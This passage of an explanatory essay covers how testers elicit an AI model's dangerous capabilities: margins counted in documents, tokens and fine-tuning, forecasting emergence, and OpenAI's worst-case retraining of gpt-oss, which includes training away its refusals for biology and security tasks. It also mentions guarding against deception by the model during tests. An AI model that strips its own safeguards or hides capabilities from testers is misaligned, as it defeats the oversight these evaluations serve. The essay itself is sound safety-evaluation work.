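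Suppose a model's score depends on *B*, the number of relevant documents in its prompt:

S(B) = 0.9 − 0.6e^(−B/B₀)

The model scores 30% with no documents and approaches 90% as the supply grows. B₀ sets the pace, since after B₀ documents the model has covered 63% of the distance between those two scores. If a regulator treats 80% as dangerous, the model gets there when B = B₀ ln 6, or about 1.79 × B₀. Take a fast learner with a B₀ of 10 and a slow learner with a B₀ of 1,000:

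| Documents supplied | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 54% | 30% |
| 18 | 80% | 31% |
| 100 | 90% | 36% |
| 1,790 | 90% | 80% |

Both models would score 50 points below the danger level on a closed-book test and receive the same certificate. But the fast learner needs 18 documents to reach that level, while the slow learner needs about 1,790. A safety margin is therefore more informative when it measures how much help a model needs to reach the danger level than when it is given in points.

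Five documents are enough to tell these two models apart, but not to find the fast learner's margin. A curve that passes through 30% and 54% could still level off at 75% and never become dangerous, so the tester has to keep adding documents until the score either levels off or crosses the line. Real curves may not be smooth. GPT-4o's score on the Game of 24 jumped once it had saved one good program, and a single document might likewise contain the one step a model lacks, so it makes sense to supply the most useful documents first.

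### What users can add after the test

Some of the help comes from techniques that nobody had applied to the model, or even invented, at the time of the test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published improvements of this kind and sorted them into five types: tools, better prompts, *scaffolding* (software that organises a model's work), picking the best of several answers, and generating new training data. To compare them, they estimated how much extra computation in the original training would have produced the same gain.

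Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A tester who examined only the plain model might therefore have certified something much weaker than what a user could cheaply build from it. The figures come from models of 2023 and earlier, and the gains differed from task to task, so testers can't use a factor of five as a margin everywhere.

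Extra running time can matter as much, according to *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 publication by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute tested agents with token budgets of different sizes. About 8% of the tasks in its own set of short security tasks were solved only when agents had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on programming tests by about 25%.

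A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a security task could be, in human working time, before an agent's chance of success fell to 80%. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

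Learning during the test partly explains this. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries something else is using information it didn't have at the start. The gains seem largest in programming, security and mathematics, where agents can check their own work. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

Newer models also gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A margin based on how much last year's model gained from a larger budget may therefore be too small for this year's.

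AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a serious problem for a safety claim, which needs an upper bound. The institute is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.

### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Testers can turn the early warning they get from fine-tuning small models into a forecast. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, predicted when larger models would begin to beat guessing. Their equation has the same shape as the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted, with a different measure of the model's progress in training:

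accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

*L* is the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts its training text and falls as training continues. *B* is now the accuracy the model gets by guessing, *E* is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and *A* is the slope.

More fine-tuning examples moved *E* to a higher loss, and so to weaker models, following the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, α and *C* are constants fitted to the results. To predict when a model would succeed without any fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

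They fitted the formulas using only saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights, which did no better than guessing or barely better, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were accurate to within 0.1 units of loss. By leaving out the later copies, they then measured how early a forecast could be made:

| Test | Computation of the first model to succeed, relative to the models used for the forecast |
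|---|---|
| MMLU (general exam) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical correctness) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

Meta's Llama 2 models, which had up to 70 billion weights, solved almost none of a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check the forecast.

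A warning of two to four times the computation is useful but short. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most single improvements were worth more than five times the computation, so one new technique might take a model from the warning to the dangerous point. The forecast also assumes that nobody has fine-tuned the model. If users can fine-tune it, the dangerous point comes earlier, at the value of *E* for the number of examples a determined user could collect.

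Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. The experiments with equal practice suggest some of the shift on MMLU came from learning the multiple-choice format. For forecasting, the cause matters less than whether the pattern continues in larger models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so anyone could download and retrain them. Testing only the released version would have shown little about what the models could do after retraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

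OpenAI therefore made those changes itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with expert knowledge of training, specialist data and several million dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger model by reinforcement learning in two ways:

1. They rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused.
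2. They trained it to do well in biology or in computer security. For biology, it had a web browser and a mixture of public and specialist questions, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. For security, it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' level of about 20%. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the gain in biology came from ending the refusals and training with the browser, so the zero alone would not have shown how much the released model knew.

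The security training achieved little. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on simulated networks the model solved nothing without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than 4 percentage points.

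One of the security results is close to a margin measured in units of help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Whether that margin is wide or narrow depends on the use. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

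A model meets OpenAI's standard for "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI had already placed its o3 model below that level, and the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached the level in biology or security. Other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues judged that the release added only a little risk.

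That is much better evidence than a test of the released model, but it doesn't prove how capable the model could become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolding simple, and that further training on biology text, including documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have made the model more capable. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

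How durable a safeguard is also seems to depend on the kind of model. O'Brien and colleagues' language models, trained on filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### Margins, conditions and repeat tests

Testers can respond to these problems by eliciting as much ability as possible and adding a safety margin. This is expensive. Few outside testers could match the resources OpenAI assumed for its attacker, and assembling the training data takes specialists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers who refine their prompts or scoring to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. Others can then judge whether the final test was fair. In 2025, AISI published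 a checklist for elicitation experiments, which includes a baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaking test data.

The size of the margin still depends on a guess about what resources users will have later. A margin of 18 documents gives little assurance once a search tool can fetch 20 at a time. Computation gets cheaper too, so a criminal group may be able to afford in a few years what only a government can afford now.

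The developer can more easily support a narrower claim, such as that the model stayed below 80% with up to five documents, no web access, no fine-tuning and 2.5 million tokens per task. Even if that claim is true, it protects people only if something keeps users within those conditions. A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit uploads, tools and running time, but it can't enforce these limits on someone who has downloaded the weights.

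Even a company that controls the conditions will change them as it improves its product. It can test again whenever it adds a tool, enlarges the memory or updates the weights. It then doesn't have to predict every future improvement, but it pays for each new test, and frequent updates may leave little time for a thorough one. To save money, the company could begin with a quick test and continue only if it finds something worrying. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes similar advice from France's evaluation institute for testers with few resources. The quick test should include some documents, because a closed-book version would not have shown the difference between the fast and slow learners.

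The equation gives a rough estimate of when a system that learns during use will reach the danger level. If the two models start at zero and save one relevant document a day, the fast learner reaches that level in 18 days and the slow learner in almost five years. Testing every three months would be far too infrequent for the fast learner and more than adequate for the slow one, so the tester needs to know how fast a model learns before choosing the interval.

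Before releasing downloadable weights, a developer has to elicit the model's capabilities strongly and leave a generous margin, because it can't recall copies if a later test goes badly.

### Whether strong elicitation overstates the risk

One objection is that strong elicitation can teach the model new abilities. A tester who trains a model on hundreds of biology problems may measure a more dangerous model than the one the developer made, and may cause the developer to withhold a useful product. Wallace and colleagues' biology result is ambiguous for this reason, because ending the refusals uncovered existing ability, but training on specialist data may have added some.

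The usual reply is that someone misusing the model could teach it too. If the claim is about what someone could do with the weights, an ability that a few days of training can add is part of the risk, whether or not the model had it beforehand. Evaluators can therefore set aside the distinction between elicitation and teaching here, though it is important for claims about stored knowledge.

That reply is convincing for gpt-oss, but it holds only if a misuser could do the same teaching. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their datasets probably took more expertise to build than a novice has, so their result is an upper estimate for novices. If a company runs a model on its own computers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, a score after fine-tuning mainly shows what would happen if someone stole the weights. The reply is also weak when the danger is that a model might act harmfully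 without any misuser, unless the model could arrange its own training.

It also doesn't justify elicitation that only fits the model to the test's own questions, which the Network warns against. Memorised answers would not help a misuser, so the higher score would overstate the risk. OpenAI guarded against this by keeping the professional puzzles out of training and blocking websites that contained solutions. A tester can also publish the scores before and after training, along with the amount and kind of training in between, so readers can decide which score fits the misuser they have in mind.

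### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, reflects much the same view. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant part, Appendix 3.2. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning and changing the running time, scaffolding, tools and prompts.

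Matching the test to the misuser partly answers the objection about teaching, because it ties the amount of training to what a realistic attacker could manage. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that the code also requires safety margins when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. Neither requirement specifies a number of documents, tokens or training examples, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

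Companies make similar commitments in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The common elements include eliciting a model's full abilities and setting rules on when and how often to test it, including after release.

In 2026, attention moved to risks that arise before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Its guidelines are an early version of a framework the company is still developing. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* likewise observed that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks now emerge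 during development. AISI hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements.

None of these elicitation requirements is written for systems that keep learning after release, though some apply to them indirectly. If customers will use an assistant with a permanent memory, the EU's requirement to match the expected use gives testers good reason to include that memory. Frequent enough tests after release would catch some later changes. OpenAI's proposal concerns training runs, so it would cover a product that updates its weights from customers' conversations only if those updates counted as a training run. The Network's guidance leaves out tests of agents, which its members plan to work on next.

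A tester can partly fill this gap by giving the system, before testing it, as much material as it is likely to take in before the next test. If the two learners each save one document a day and the next test is 90 days away, the tester would give each of them 90 documents. The fast learner would score 90% and fail, and the slow learner would score 35% and pass.
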